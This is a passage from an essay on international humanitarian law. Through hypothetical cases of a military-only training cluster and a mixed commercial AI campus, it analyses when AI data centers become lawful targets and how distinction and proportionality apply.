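Kalpouzos says that a data center used solely or primarily for military applications is targetable. Suppose two states have been at war for a month, and one of them is using a cluster in the desert only to train a model that will direct its drones. The cluster has its own generators, and the army plans to use the model as soon as it is finished. Most lawyers would probably agree that this cluster is targetable.

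The attacker would still have to consider the people inside. If 60 civilian technicians work there by day and 10 by night, it should attack at night unless a night attack would be less likely to succeed. Delaying an important weapon by several weeks could probably justify the risk to 10 people, though the law doesn't define the limit.

After day 90, the cluster would still be a lawful target if the army ran the model there. If the army instead took a copy of the model elsewhere and gave the chips to a university, the site would become civilian again, and an attack on day 108 based on old intelligence could be unlawful.

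The attacker would struggle most to establish that the cluster does only military work. A remote location is weak evidence of that, because land and power are often cheaper in remote areas. The Modern War Institute reports that 67 percent of planned new American data centers are in rural areas.

### A commercial campus with millions of users

Suppose the enemy's largest AI company has a campus of ten buildings. It is training its next general model in two of them and running its current model for millions of users in the other eight. The army is one of many customers, and its requests go to three of those eight.

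If the army uses the answers to plan operations, the three buildings that handle its requests can be military objectives, while the other five remain civilian. The two training buildings qualify only if there is good evidence that the army will use the next model in the war. Alcala and Nasu might accept a contract as evidence. Klonowska and Schmitt look at the work the building itself does or will do for the armed forces, not at the company's contract with them. An attacker whose real aim was to stop the next model might therefore have its best legal case for striking the three buildings that handle the army's requests, even though that model isn't in them.

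An attack on the three buildings could still be disproportionate. If the company could quickly move the army's requests to another city, the attacker would gain little. The Gulf strikes showed that some civilian customers would not move as easily, though the attacker might expect them to. The attacker would have to give particular weight to any hospital it knew relied on the campus. If hackers could shut off only the army's account, the attacker would have to choose that over missiles, in the ICRC's view.

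The company could make the rest of the campus safer by handling the army's requests somewhere else. Microsoft already reserves two cloud regions, served by data centers in Iowa and Virginia, for the US Defense Department. Moving the army's requests would leave the two training buildings with a strong claim to be civilian, at least until the army wanted the next model.
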